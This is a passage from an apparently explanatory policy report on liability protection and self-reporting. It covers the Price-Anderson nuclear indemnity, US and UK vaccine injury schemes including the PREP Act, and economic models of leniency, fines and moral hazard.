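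The original Act contained a true indemnity, under which the government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance. The Act capped total recovery at the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with contributions from the reactor owners. By the early 1980s there were enough large reactors for these contributions to cover the whole share, and the federal indemnity for those reactors ended.

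The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current rules for reactors of at least 100 megawatts, which include every commercial reactor now running in the United States. Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, whoever caused it. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a 5 per cent surcharge. Together with the site's insurance, this caps the industry's liability at about $16.3 billion.

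The table shows who would pay for accidents of three sizes, each involving one reactor.

| Total claims | Site's insurers | All reactor owners together | Cost per reactor | Left for Congress or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $100 million | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $33.7 billion |

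After the $10 billion accident, a company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. It could spread the cost over more than four years, because the Act limits the premiums to $24.7 million per reactor per year. This protects the owners' finances, but some victims might have to wait for compensation. A federal court would also have to approve a plan for dividing the money, because the Act requires this when payments exceed 15 per cent of the funds, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

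After a $50 billion accident, Congress would have to consider how to cover the $33.7 billion above the liability limit, but the Act does not say where the money should come from. For large reactors, this arrangement is closer to an immunity than an indemnity, because the owners would not owe the extra money and victims would have no guarantee that the government would pay it. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless describes the NRC as indemnifying reactor owners above the limit.

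The federal government still indemnifies smaller reactors. NuScale, an American company, has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. The operator of such a plant would need no more than $74 million of insurance and would pay no retrospective premiums. The government would pay claims above the insurance until the total reached $560 million, the same limit as in 1957.

The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave money to families who had evacuated, and some later returned what they had not spent. The NRC puts the total cost of claims and litigation at about $71 million, all within the first layer of insurance. No accident has yet required the shared premiums, so nobody knows how smoothly reactor owners would pay them after a disaster.

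In March 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act for 40 years, to the end of 2065. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) notes that the renewal needed only "the change of a single number". Existing reactors would have kept their cover for as long as they operate even without the extension, so it matters most to companies planning new ones. Those companies now have far more certainty than companies that share information about cyber threats under a law Congress keeps renewing for a few months at a time. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear objected in *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* that the House had passed the extension without a public hearing.

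### What the owners have to disclose

Reactor owners must report accidents and many lesser faults to the NRC, the most urgent within an hour. These duties come mainly from the NRC's safety rules. An owner that conceals a fault can be fined or lose its licence, but victims keep their right to compensation. The RBS scheme differed because the Treasury could withhold money from RBS, the recipient, whereas cancelling a reactor's cover would punish the people living near it.

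The Act also reduces the owner's legal risk from admitting mistakes. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims would not need to prove that it had been careless. An engineer's report admitting a mistake could decide an ordinary lawsuit, but after a severe release the owner would generally be liable, up to the same limit, with or without the report. The report could still lead to penalties or affect a lawsuit over a smaller accident.

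The shared premiums give owners a reason to watch one another, since an accident at any plant could cost each of them up to $165.9 million per reactor. This may be one reason they support the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose confidential safety reports were at issue in the *Critical Mass* case. The premiums do less to discipline a careless owner, because an owner whose reactor has an accident pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else, though it would probably lose its plant. The NRC also requires every site to have at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance to make the reactor safe and clean up after an accident.

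### Full cover for the government's own contractors

The Department of Energy owns laboratories, nuclear weapons plants and old nuclear sites, but private companies and universities run most of them. Under a separate part of the Price-Anderson Act, the department indemnifies these contractors for all their liability for a nuclear accident, up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. The 2024 law also raised the limit for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion.

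A contractor with this indemnity pays nothing towards the victims' compensation, even if it caused the accident, which creates a moral hazard. In response, Congress made indemnified contractors, and their subcontractors and suppliers, liable in 1988 to fines for breaking the department's nuclear safety rules. It also made knowing and wilful violations a crime. The department can therefore punish a contractor for unsafe work while accident victims still receive compensation.

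The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993) sets a maximum fine of $262,614 per violation as of July 2026. The Department of Energy starts with the full amount for the most serious violations, half for the next level and a tenth for the least serious. It can treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence, particularly if the contractor knew or should have known about the problem and failed to report and correct it.

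The policy calls early reporting by contractors the most important goal of the enforcement programme, because contractors will almost always learn about a problem before the department does. Finding and promptly reporting its own violation can cut a contractor's starting fine by up to half. Thorough repairs can reduce it by up to another half, while slow or minimal repairs can increase it by the same amount.

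Suppose a contractor finds that its staff have been storing plutonium in unsuitable containers, a middle-level violation with a starting fine of $131,307. If it reports the problem immediately, the fine may fall to about $65,650, and excellent repairs could reduce it to zero. If it conceals the problem for 30 days until an inspector finds it, and then responds badly, the fine could reach $5.9 million. Even if the chance of discovery is only one in ten, the expected fine for concealment is about $590,000.

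For the software supplier with the flawed payments code, reporting cost more than staying silent, even when the state removed one of its two liabilities. The Energy Department's contractor is in a much better position, because the state would pay for a nuclear accident whether or not the contractor had reported the containers, and the report reduces the fine it still faces.

The department may waive the entire fine if it did not already know of the violation, the violation was not wilful or one that an earlier repair should have prevented, and the contractor is fixing it and agrees to prevent a repeat. It usually gives no credit for a report that it had to press the contractor to make. It is also sceptical when an accident has already exposed the problem, because contractors could otherwise wait for an accident before reporting. A contractor generally gets no reduction for identifying a fault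 after someone has been contaminated if it could reasonably have found the fault earlier.

Information a contractor gives the department must be complete and accurate in all important respects, and the contractor must not hide or destroy information about a violation. The policy normally imposes no penalty for an honest error if the contractor corrects it before the department has relied on the statement or questioned it. The same applies if the statement was accurate when made and the contractor corrects it when new evidence appears.

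The 1988 law exempted seven named contractors from the fines, including the University of California, which then ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. The exemption does not apply to contracts signed since August 2005, but a non-profit contractor cannot be fined more in a year than the fees it earns from the department. The fines are also very small compared with the cost of a serious accident. A large contractor may worry more about losing its contract, which the department can end whether or not it imposes a fine.

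### Britain's limit on nuclear claims

Britain, like the United States, caps what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. The cap was £140 million when the Sellafield bidders demanded their indemnity in 2008. Revised treaties that took effect in January 2022 raised it to €700 million for a standard site, and it increases yearly until it reaches €1.2 billion.

The main difference from the United States is that British operators do not share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the treaties, public money covers any gap between the operator's limit and €1.2 billion, and the member countries jointly provide another €300 million. The treaties therefore define taxpayers' share of the cost, while the American Act leaves it to a future Congress. But the British total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American one.

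Some countries, including Germany and Japan, do not cap a nuclear operator's liability, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). German power stations must have €2.5 billion available for claims, while large Japanese reactors need only ¥120 billion. Whether claims above these amounts are paid depends on what else the operator owns. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the operator had unlimited liability but could not pay for everything, so the Japanese government had to intervene.

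### Is the American cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that its cap on liability lets reactor owners avoid paying for the worst accidents they could cause. Without the cap, owners would need to buy more insurance or persuade investors to accept the risk, and nuclear electricity would cost more. The cap is therefore a subsidy to the owners, even if the government never pays anything.

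Economists have tried to measure the subsidy by estimating the expected cost of accidents above the liability limit. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later found an error in the calculation and reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000, which it thought was less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

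The results vary so much because they depend on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. If a disaster caused $100 billion of damage, $83.7 billion of it would be above the present cap. The table shows how the value of the cap changes with the yearly chance of such a disaster at each reactor.

| Yearly chance per reactor | Value of the cap per reactor per year |
|---|---|
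| 1 in 1,000,000 | $84,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $837,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million |

The assumed damage is plausible. According to the Congressional Research Service, media reports put the harm to the public from Fukushima at more than $90 billion. Three reactors released radiation there, and each would trigger a separate set of premiums under the American system, so the liability limit for a similar disaster would be $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

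Supporters of the Act reply that taxpayers have paid very little and that victims get something valuable in return for the cap. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, puts the combined cover for large reactors at about $16.1 billion per accident. Without the Act, a victim might have to prove negligence against a company that owned little besides one ruined power station. Such a company could go bankrupt long before it had paid $16 billion, so the cap may reduce victims' compensation less than it appears to, and in many accidents they would be better off with the Act.

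This is a good argument for the shared premiums but a weaker one for the cap. Congress could keep the pool and still let victims pursue the company at fault for the rest, as Germany does. The industry says it could not build new reactors under those rules. That is hard to square with a subsidy worth only $600,000 a year, unless investors care much more about the small chance of ruin than about the average cost. They probably do. The small chance of a disaster also makes the average a poor guide to what the cap might one day cost people living near a reactor.

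## Vaccine makers' protection and how withholding information forfeits it

Like the first reactor owners, American vaccine makers wanted protection against losses that insurers would not cover. Congress provided it through laws passed in 1976, 1986 and 2005. These laws differ greatly in what happens to a company that hides what it knows about its product.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford decided to offer everyone in the country a vaccine, and in April he approved a law providing over $135 million for it. The vaccine makers' insurers then refused to cover the programme. Two years earlier, an appeals court had upheld an order for Wyeth to pay $200,000 to the family of a child who caught polio after taking its vaccine,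 because nobody had warned her parents of the risk. If 200 million people had the flu vaccine, thousands would fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and insurers feared the cost of fighting those people's lawsuits even if the vaccine was harmless.

Officials first looked for a solution in the purchase contracts. The Antideficiency Act prevented them from making an open-ended promise to pay damages, so they drafted a narrower clause that gave the government certain responsibilities. If the government failed to carry them out and someone sued a maker as a result, the government would pay the maker's damages and legal fees. The makers would remain responsible for all other claims. In July the makers' lawyers were nearly satisfied, but the insurers still thought the protection inadequate.

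GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that some states could not get insurance either, and that the problem threatened the whole programme. In August Congress required anyone injured by the vaccine to claim against the federal government instead of the makers. The government could then recover its costs from a maker that had been negligent.

Vaccinations began on 1 October and stopped in mid-December, after doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among recipients. By then about 45 million people had been vaccinated. Researchers later estimated that there was one extra case for roughly every 100,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic never came. The government received about 4,000 claims and took years to pay out roughly $90 million, or $2 per person vaccinated. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) examined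 whether the Department of Justice had enough staff to handle the claims.

In 1977 GAO urged Congress to settle a national policy on liability before the country needed another mass vaccination programme. Congress did not pass a general law for such emergencies until 2005.

### A fund for childhood vaccines

The next crisis came in the late 1970s and 1980s, when parents brought a surge of lawsuits over the routine combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Some makers left the market and the others raised their prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a compensation fund.

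A family that believes a vaccine has injured a child must first claim from the fund. Specialised court officers called special masters decide the claim, and the family does not have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries and the time after vaccination in which symptoms must appear. If the child's case matches the table, the special master usually presumes that the vaccine was the cause. For other injuries, the family must prove that the vaccine was the cause. A family unhappy with the result can usually reject it and sue the maker, within limits.

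The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the people and programmes that buy vaccines bear most of the cost. By September 2025 the fund had made 12,409 payments totalling $4.89 billion, an average of about $394,000. Special masters had found the claimant eligible for compensation in 48 per cent of the claims they had decided. A maker pays the same tax per dose whatever the vaccine's safety record, so the tax does little to reward safer vaccines.

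The Act also requires makers and health care providers to report any event listed in the table and any reaction listed in the maker's leaflet as a reason to avoid the vaccine. The public can see everything in these reports except details that identify the patient. NASA's aviation scheme, by contrast, removes the reporter's identity before publication. A maker gets no immunity for filing a report, although Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules allow it to state that the report is not an admission that the vaccine caused the injury.

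### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

The Act protects a maker from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" if it prepared the vaccine properly and supplied proper directions and warnings. The Supreme Court interpreted "unavoidable" in a case brought by the parents of Hannah Bruesewitz, who began having seizures in 1992, when she was six months old, within a day of receiving a dose of the combined vaccine. After a special master rejected the family's claim, her parents sued Wyeth, arguing that the company could have sold a safer design.

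The Congressional Research Service's *NCVIP* (2011) describes the two possible readings of the Act. It might bar every claim that a vaccine was badly designed, or it might require the maker to show in each case that the side effects were unavoidable. The Court chose the first reading by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different design could avoid almost any side effect, so the word "unavoidable" would have no effect under the second reading. In his view, Congress had left vaccine design to the FDA and compensation for victims to the fund.

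Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected that the ruling left nobody to make sure that companies improved their vaccines as science advanced. The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but it does not normally require a maker to adopt the best available design. If juries cannot judge a design, the FDA has to, which makes safety information from the maker more important because much of what the FDA knows about a vaccine comes from there.

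### What a maker loses by hiding information

After *Bruesewitz*, a family can still sue over a faulty batch or inadequate warnings. In a case about warnings, if the maker shows that it complied with the relevant FDA requirements in all material respects, the court presumes that its warnings were proper. Even if the maker loses, compliance generally protects it from punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and can far exceed the victim's loss.

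Under the U.S. Code, a vaccine maker loses both advantages if it committed fraud or intentionally and wrongfully withheld information from the government while seeking approval for the vaccine. It also loses them if it intentionally and wrongfully withheld information about safety or effectiveness after approval.

Suppose a company's trial shows that its vaccine sometimes causes seizures, and the company leaves this out of its application to the FDA. A family whose child has had seizures would have to take these steps:

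1. The family claims from the fund, and either loses or turns down the award.
2. It sues the company, which argues that it complied with FDA requirements and that the court should presume its warnings were proper.
3. The family shows that the company intentionally withheld the trial results and that they relate to the child's injury.
4. Without the presumption, the family still has to prove that the warnings were inadequate and that this caused the injury.
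5. If it wins, it can ask for punitive damages.

The family has the burden of proof at the third step, but it may not need to reach it. A company that broke the FDA's reporting rules may be unable to show that it complied with the agency's requirements, and without that showing the presumption never arises. The family can also defeat the presumption without proving concealment, by showing that the company failed to take due care. This requires "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual in civil cases. The Act sets no such standard for proving that the company withheld information.

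The evidence is harder to get because the maker is not a party to the claim against the fund, and the family has no automatic right to see its files. Most families with a good claim take the fund's money and never sue. So although the no-fault fund compensates people more quickly, it also makes lawyers less likely to find hidden trial results. The government has to make up for this with its own inspections and penalties. A maker that intentionally destroys or conceals required safety records can face a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each occurrence, and its staff can be prosecuted.

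There is no well-known case of a vaccine maker losing its protection for withholding information. This could mean that makers are honest, that the threat of losing protection deters them, or that concealment is too hard to prove, and the lawsuits so far do not show which. Withholding information matters legally only if the information would have made a difference. In March 2025 a federal judge in North Carolina ruled for Merck in about 200 lawsuits alleging that it had hidden the risks of its Gardasil vaccine. He held that the evidence linking Gardasil to the plaintiffs' illnesses was too weak for federal rules to have let Merck add the warnings they wanted.

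### Claims that a company deceived the regulator

In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court made it harder to sue over such deception. Buckman, a consulting firm, had helped a manufacturer seek FDA clearance for bone screws. After the FDA refused to clear the screws for use in the spine, the companies applied again, saying they were for arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them for that use, but surgeons used them in spines. Injured patients claimed that the companies had lied to the FDA and that the screws would otherwise never have reached the market.

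The Court ruled against the patients. Federal law already let the FDA investigate and punish fraud, and the agency could balance its response against its other aims. State juries might upset that balance. The Court also feared that companies would send the agency large numbers of documents it did not want, in case a jury later decided they had held something back. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result, but thought the case would have been different if the FDA itself had found fraud and acted on it.

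*Buckman* barred patients from suing a company simply for lying to the FDA. It did not decide what happens when a law protects a company from ordinary claims unless the company lied. Michigan had passed such a law for drug makers in 1995. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit ruled that a patient could use the exception only if the FDA had already found fraud. The Second Circuit disagreed in 2006. It reasoned that the patients in its case were suing over injuries from a diabetes drug and needed to prove fraud only to overcome the company's defence. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left both rulings in place. Michigan abolished the drug makers' immunity in 2023.

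The Second Circuit had the better argument, because a legislature that grants immunity on condition of honesty has not agreed to protect dishonest companies. The Sixth Circuit's approach gives them much of that protection anyway. The 1986 vaccine act should avoid the problem, because *Buckman* was about a conflict between federal law and state claims, and Congress wrote the act's forfeiture clauses into federal law.

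### Near-total immunity in an emergency

Congress gave makers more protection in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, passed after the anthrax letters of 2001 and amid fears of a flu pandemic. The health secretary can declare that a disease is, or might become, a public health emergency, and name the vaccines, drugs or devices the country needs against it. No court can review this declaration. It gives companies that make or distribute these products, and people who plan or carry out their use, immunity from all claims for losses related to that use. Under the U.S. Code, these losses include death, fear of injury and the interruption of a business.

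The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". A victim must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant:

- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knew that it had no legal or factual justification; and
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

Recklessness is not enough to forfeit the protection. The victim must sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., set out the facts in detail and attach a sworn statement from a doctor who did not treat them. The victim cannot demand documents until the defendant has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. If the defendant appeals against a refusal to dismiss, the victim must wait for that decision too. Someone who suspects that a company hid its trial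 results would therefore have to describe the misconduct before seeing the company's files.

Makers and distributors have a further defence if federal health or drug law regulates their conduct. Such conduct does not count as wilful misconduct unless the government has brought an enforcement action and obtained a remedy, such as a conviction, an injunction or a recall. Hiding trial results from the FDA would almost certainly be regulated conduct. If a company deceived the FDA so well that the agency never took action, the patient could not win. This resembles the condition Stevens suggested in *Buckman*, but here it applies even to a patient suing over a serious injury.

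One argument for making the government act first is that the FDA can tell an important omission from a trivial one better than a jury can. Another is that a company asked to produce hundreds of millions of doses quickly may refuse if every disputed form could lead to a trial. But the government may have paid for the vaccine and told people to take it, so it has its own reasons not to look for fraud. The forfeiture condition in the PREP Act therefore depends on the FDA's willingness to admit that a company fooled it.

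### The seven-day notice defence

The PREP Act rewards prompt reporting, but only by the people who run vaccination programmes or give the vaccine. The Act calls them "program planners", such as a state government or an employer that organises vaccinations, and "qualified persons", usually doctors, nurses or pharmacists. They have a complete defence against a claim of wilful misconduct if they followed the health secretary's directions and the authorities received notice of relevant serious injuries or deaths within seven days of discovery.

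Suppose a pharmacist follows the official guidance and learns on 1 March that a customer has died after a vaccination. Telling the state health department by 8 March lets the pharmacist use the defence if another customer later sues over the same side effect. A pharmacist who waits until April loses the defence, but the customer would still have to prove wilful misconduct. Failing to report on time carries only a small penalty, because the ordinary immunity already protects almost everyone.

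The defence does not cover vaccine makers, who usually know the most about their vaccines' risks. They have reporting duties under other laws, but the Act does not make their immunity depend on meeting those duties.

### Compensation for COVID-19 injuries

People whom the PREP Act bars from suing can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs. By 1 June 2026 it had received 14,152 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and other products, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had decided 7,407 of them, found 109 eligible and paid 60. The table shows why it denied the rest.

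| Reason for denial | Claims | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records not submitted | 2,944 | 40 per cent |
| Missed deadline | 2,633 | 36 per cent |
| Not enough proof, or no covered injury | 1,457 | 20 per cent |
| Product not covered or not specified | 264 | 4 per cent |

KFF contrasts the childhood fund's 48 per cent success rate with a rate of under 1 per cent for COVID-19 vaccine claims. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the first figure is a share of decided claims and the second is a share of all claims filed. Among decided claims, the COVID-19 rate was about 1.4 per cent in March 2026, still far below the childhood fund's rate.

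The programme's rules explain some of it. As GAO notes, people must file within a year of receiving the product, while the childhood fund generally allows three years from the first symptom. The programme does not pay lawyers, hold hearings or allow appeals to a court. It was also designed for small emergencies, and had received only 491 claims in its first decade. Many of the rejected claims may have had no merit, since anyone can file one and HRSA says that falling ill after a vaccination does not by itself prove that the vaccine caused the illness. But people who missed the deadline never found out whether their claims had merit, and in most cases they cannot sue the maker either, so they bear the whole loss.

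### Britain's indemnities and fixed payment

Britain relied more on contracts. Its medicines regulations already gave makers some immunity when the government authorised an unlicensed vaccine in a pandemic. That immunity did not cover claims under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes a producer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. From 2020 the government therefore indemnified its COVID-19 vaccine suppliers and told Parliament about the resulting contingent liabilities.

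Injured people can still sue. In 2023, patients who had rare blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's vaccine, and relatives of some who died, began claims against the company in the High Court. If they succeed, the indemnity would pass the cost to the taxpayer. The government kept many details of these agreements confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a supplier would lose its indemnity for hiding safety information.

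A separate scheme, set up in 1979, pays a fixed £120,000 to people severely disabled by a vaccine, or to the families of those killed by one. Applicants do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they must generally be at least 60 per cent disabled. For someone who needs care costing £100,000 a year, the payment would last about 14 months. By late 2024 the scheme had received more than 17,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and accepted roughly 200. People who take the payment can still sue, which matters much more in Britain than it would under the PREP Act.

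| Scheme | Whom can an injured person sue? | Who pays? | What does a maker risk by hiding safety information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US swine flu law, 1976 | The federal government | Taxpayers, unless the maker was negligent | Having to repay the government |
| US childhood vaccine act, 1986 | The maker, after claiming from the fund | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax | Losing the presumption of proper warnings, and punitive damages |
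| PREP Act, 2005 | The maker, only for wilful misconduct | Taxpayers for the few successful claims, otherwise the injured person | A lawsuit, if the government has already won a remedy |
| UK COVID-19 indemnities | The maker | Taxpayers | Unclear, because many terms are confidential |

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, said in 2025 that he would overhaul the childhood fund, which he accused of corruption without giving evidence. He wants it to cover more conditions, including autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025. Without new income, it could pay about 9,300 more awards of $500,000 each, so adding a common condition could exhaust it. Before Kennedy can make such a change, an expert commission must have at least 90 days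 to review it, and the public another 180 days to comment.

Kennedy has moved faster on reporting. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* describes a federal clinic that opened in October 2026 to study patients who report health problems after vaccination. The government also proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries and said it would require electronic health records to capture them. These measures should produce more reports from doctors, but they do not change what a maker loses by withholding its own data.

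Changes to the recommended vaccines could affect makers more. The childhood fund covers vaccines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC dropped its universal recommendations for several childhood vaccines, including those against flu and rotavirus. A federal court blocked key parts of the changes in March. If they had gone ahead, makers might have been unsure whether the fund, and the legal protection that comes with it, still covered those vaccines.

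The PREP Act declaration for COVID-19 now runs until the end of 2029. Rhoades and Valcarcel (2026) report in *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations* that Kennedy moved in June 2026 to end separate declarations that allow the emergency use of unapproved COVID-19 products. The declarations for drugs and vaccines end after a year, and those for devices end after 180 days. Fully licensed vaccines can keep their PREP Act protection, but a product that loses its emergency authorisation and has no other approval may lose protection for future use.

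The health department also planned to propose in November 2026 a table of COVID-19 injuries, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. People with a listed injury would no longer have to prove that the product caused it, and the programme's rules could give them another year to file. The table would not help the 2,944 people whose claims failed because HRSA never received their medical records, unless they could now supply those records.

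## How protection changes what firms report and how careful they are

A company first decides how much to spend on preventing harm. After an incident, a company that could lose its legal protection by hiding information has to decide whether hiding it would still be cheaper than reporting it. Protection that makes an incident cheaper to report can also reduce the company's financial incentive to prevent one.

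### The price of a confession

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out when a regulator should reward people for reporting their own violations. Suppose a regulator inspects one factory in five and fines any factory it catches after a chemical spill $1 million. A factory that hides a spill therefore pays $200,000 on average. If the regulator sets the fine for factories that confess at $200,000 or slightly less, a factory that cares only about its average costs will confess.

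In general, if *p* is the chance of discovery, *s* the penalty for a hidden violation and *r* the penalty for a reported one, a violator reports when *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

The offer should not make the factories more careless, because a spill still costs them about $200,000. The regulator also collects the same $20 million in fines, from 100 factories paying $200,000 each instead of 20 paying $1 million each. But it now has to inspect only a fifth of the 900 factories that have not confessed, so it makes 180 inspections instead of 200 and saves $200,000. Factories that dislike risk gain too, because they exchange a one-in-five chance of a $1 million fine for a certain fine of $200,000.

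In this model, every factory the inspectors visit is innocent, because the guilty ones have all confessed. The inspections are still needed, because without them factories could hide spills without being punished and would stop confessing. Kaplow and Shavell also conclude that the penalty for hiding a violation should be as high as possible. Even the threat of prison can be useful, and nobody has to go to prison if everyone reports.

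The model leaves out two important problems that real firms face. A company often has to search for its mistakes, which costs money and creates records that its opponents could use, while the factories in the model know when they have had a spill. A company may also face private claims, but in the model the regulator decides everything that a violator pays.

### Adding private claims

Suppose a company has had an incident that caused $30 million of harm. There is a 20 per cent chance that the authorities will discover it. If they do, the company will pay a $50 million fine and $30 million in private claims. If the company stays silent, it will therefore pay $16 million on average.

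The regulator offers to cut the fine to $10 million if the company reports. Reporting would still cost the company $40 million, because the victims would learn of the incident and sue. Even if the regulator waived the fine entirely, the company would pay $30 million, nearly twice the cost of staying silent. The regulator therefore cannot persuade this company to report by reducing the fine unless someone also deals with the private claims.

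If the state covers those claims, reporting costs $10 million and the company reports. But protection can also make the company less careful. If a $12 million safety system would have prevented an otherwise certain incident, the company would have bought it before the state offered protection, to avoid an expected cost of $16 million. Now it would rather have the incident, report it and pay $10 million. This is moral hazard, since the company saves $2 million at others' expense by allowing $30 million of harm.

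A $15 million fine solves both problems because reporting is still $1 million cheaper than staying silent, and the safety system is $3 million cheaper than reporting.

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Does the company report an incident? | Does it buy the $12 million safety system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $80 million | $16 million | No | Yes |
| Fine cut to $10 million | $40 million | $16 million | No | Yes |
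| Fine cut to $10 million, claims covered | $10 million | $16 million | Yes | No |
| Fine cut to $15 million, claims covered | $15 million | $16 million | Yes | Yes |

Any fine between $12 million and $16 million would work here, but a regulator would have trouble finding that range. It would need to know the chance of discovery, the likely private claims and the cost of the safety system, most of which the company knows better than the regulator. If the company also had to spend $2 million investigating to find out about the incident, it would investigate and report only if the fine were below $14 million.

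The $15 million fine also leaves some harm worth preventing. A safety system costing $20 million would save society $10 million, but the company would not buy it, because it would lose less than $20 million whether it reported an incident or stayed silent. The regulator cannot fix this by raising the fine for a reported incident to $25 million, because the company would then stay silent.

The state could instead make silence more expensive. If the fine for a concealed incident were $120 million, a silent company would face a 20 per cent chance of paying $150 million, including $30 million in private claims, so silence would have an expected cost of $30 million. The regulator could then waive the fine for companies that report and let them pay the private claims themselves. Reporting would cost the same as silence, the company would have reason to buy any safety system worth buying, and the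 state would not need to protect it from private claims. Better inspections could have a similar effect. With the original penalties, the expected cost of silence would be $30 million if the chance of discovery rose from 20 to 37.5 per cent.

These are strong reasons to consider tougher enforcement before offering protection, but they have limits. A company worth $60 million cannot pay $150 million, so the higher fine would not deter it much more than the old one. Regulators may also find it very hard to raise the chance of discovery when only the company has the information.

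### Who pays the $30 million

The company makes the same decision whether the state covers the private claims with an indemnity or bars them with an immunity, but the outcomes for victims and taxpayers are very different.

| | Company pays | Victims' uncompensated loss | Effect on the state's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, on average | $16 million | $24 million | Gains $10 million |
| Report, with an indemnity and a $15 million fine | $15 million | Nothing | Loses $15 million |
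| Report, with an immunity and a $15 million fine | $15 million | $30 million | Gains $15 million |

If the company stays silent, the victims have a one-in-five chance of recovering their $30 million, so on average they lose $24 million. An immunity removes that chance, which would leave them worse off than if the company had said nothing, although they would know what had happened and might be able to limit further harm. The state could give them the $15 million fine, which would cover half of their loss.

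Under the indemnity, the state pays the victims $30 million and gets $15 million back from the company. It could achieve the same result without a fine by making the company pay the first $15 million as an excess.

Each row of the table adds up to the same $30 million of harm, because a report cannot undo an incident that has already happened. Compared with silence, the indemnity costs the state $25 million. That may be good value if the report reveals a fault that would have caused another $30 million of harm elsewhere. If it reveals nothing useful, the state has only moved the loss from the company and its victims to the taxpayer. A government therefore needs to know whether protection brings in useful reports, which is harder to measure than the number of reports.

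### Evidence on the number of reports

The best evidence that leniency can expose hidden violations comes from cartels. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began guaranteeing immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) studied all the cartel cases the department brought over 20 years.

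Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller looked for a pattern in discoveries. If leniency helps the authorities find cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also discourages companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there are fewer to find. The American cases followed this pattern. Miller's estimates imply that the authorities became about 62 per cent more likely to detect a cartel, and that companies formed about 59 per cent fewer.

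Fewer discoveries could also mean that cartels had learned to hide better, and the department was pursuing international cartels more aggressively in the same period. Leniency also has an advantage with cartels that it lacks in most other settings. Each member knows that another could confess first and take the only immunity available, which makes silence much riskier. This risk helps explain why companies confessed even though, for nearly all of this period, they still owed their customers three times the overcharge. The software supplier with the flawed payments code doesn't face the same risk, because it has no rival that could report the flaw first and take its immunity.

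Environmental law is a closer comparison, because a factory usually breaks pollution rules on its own. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces the fine for a company that finds a violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations under the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which leniency works only if the firm has some reason to fear staying silent.

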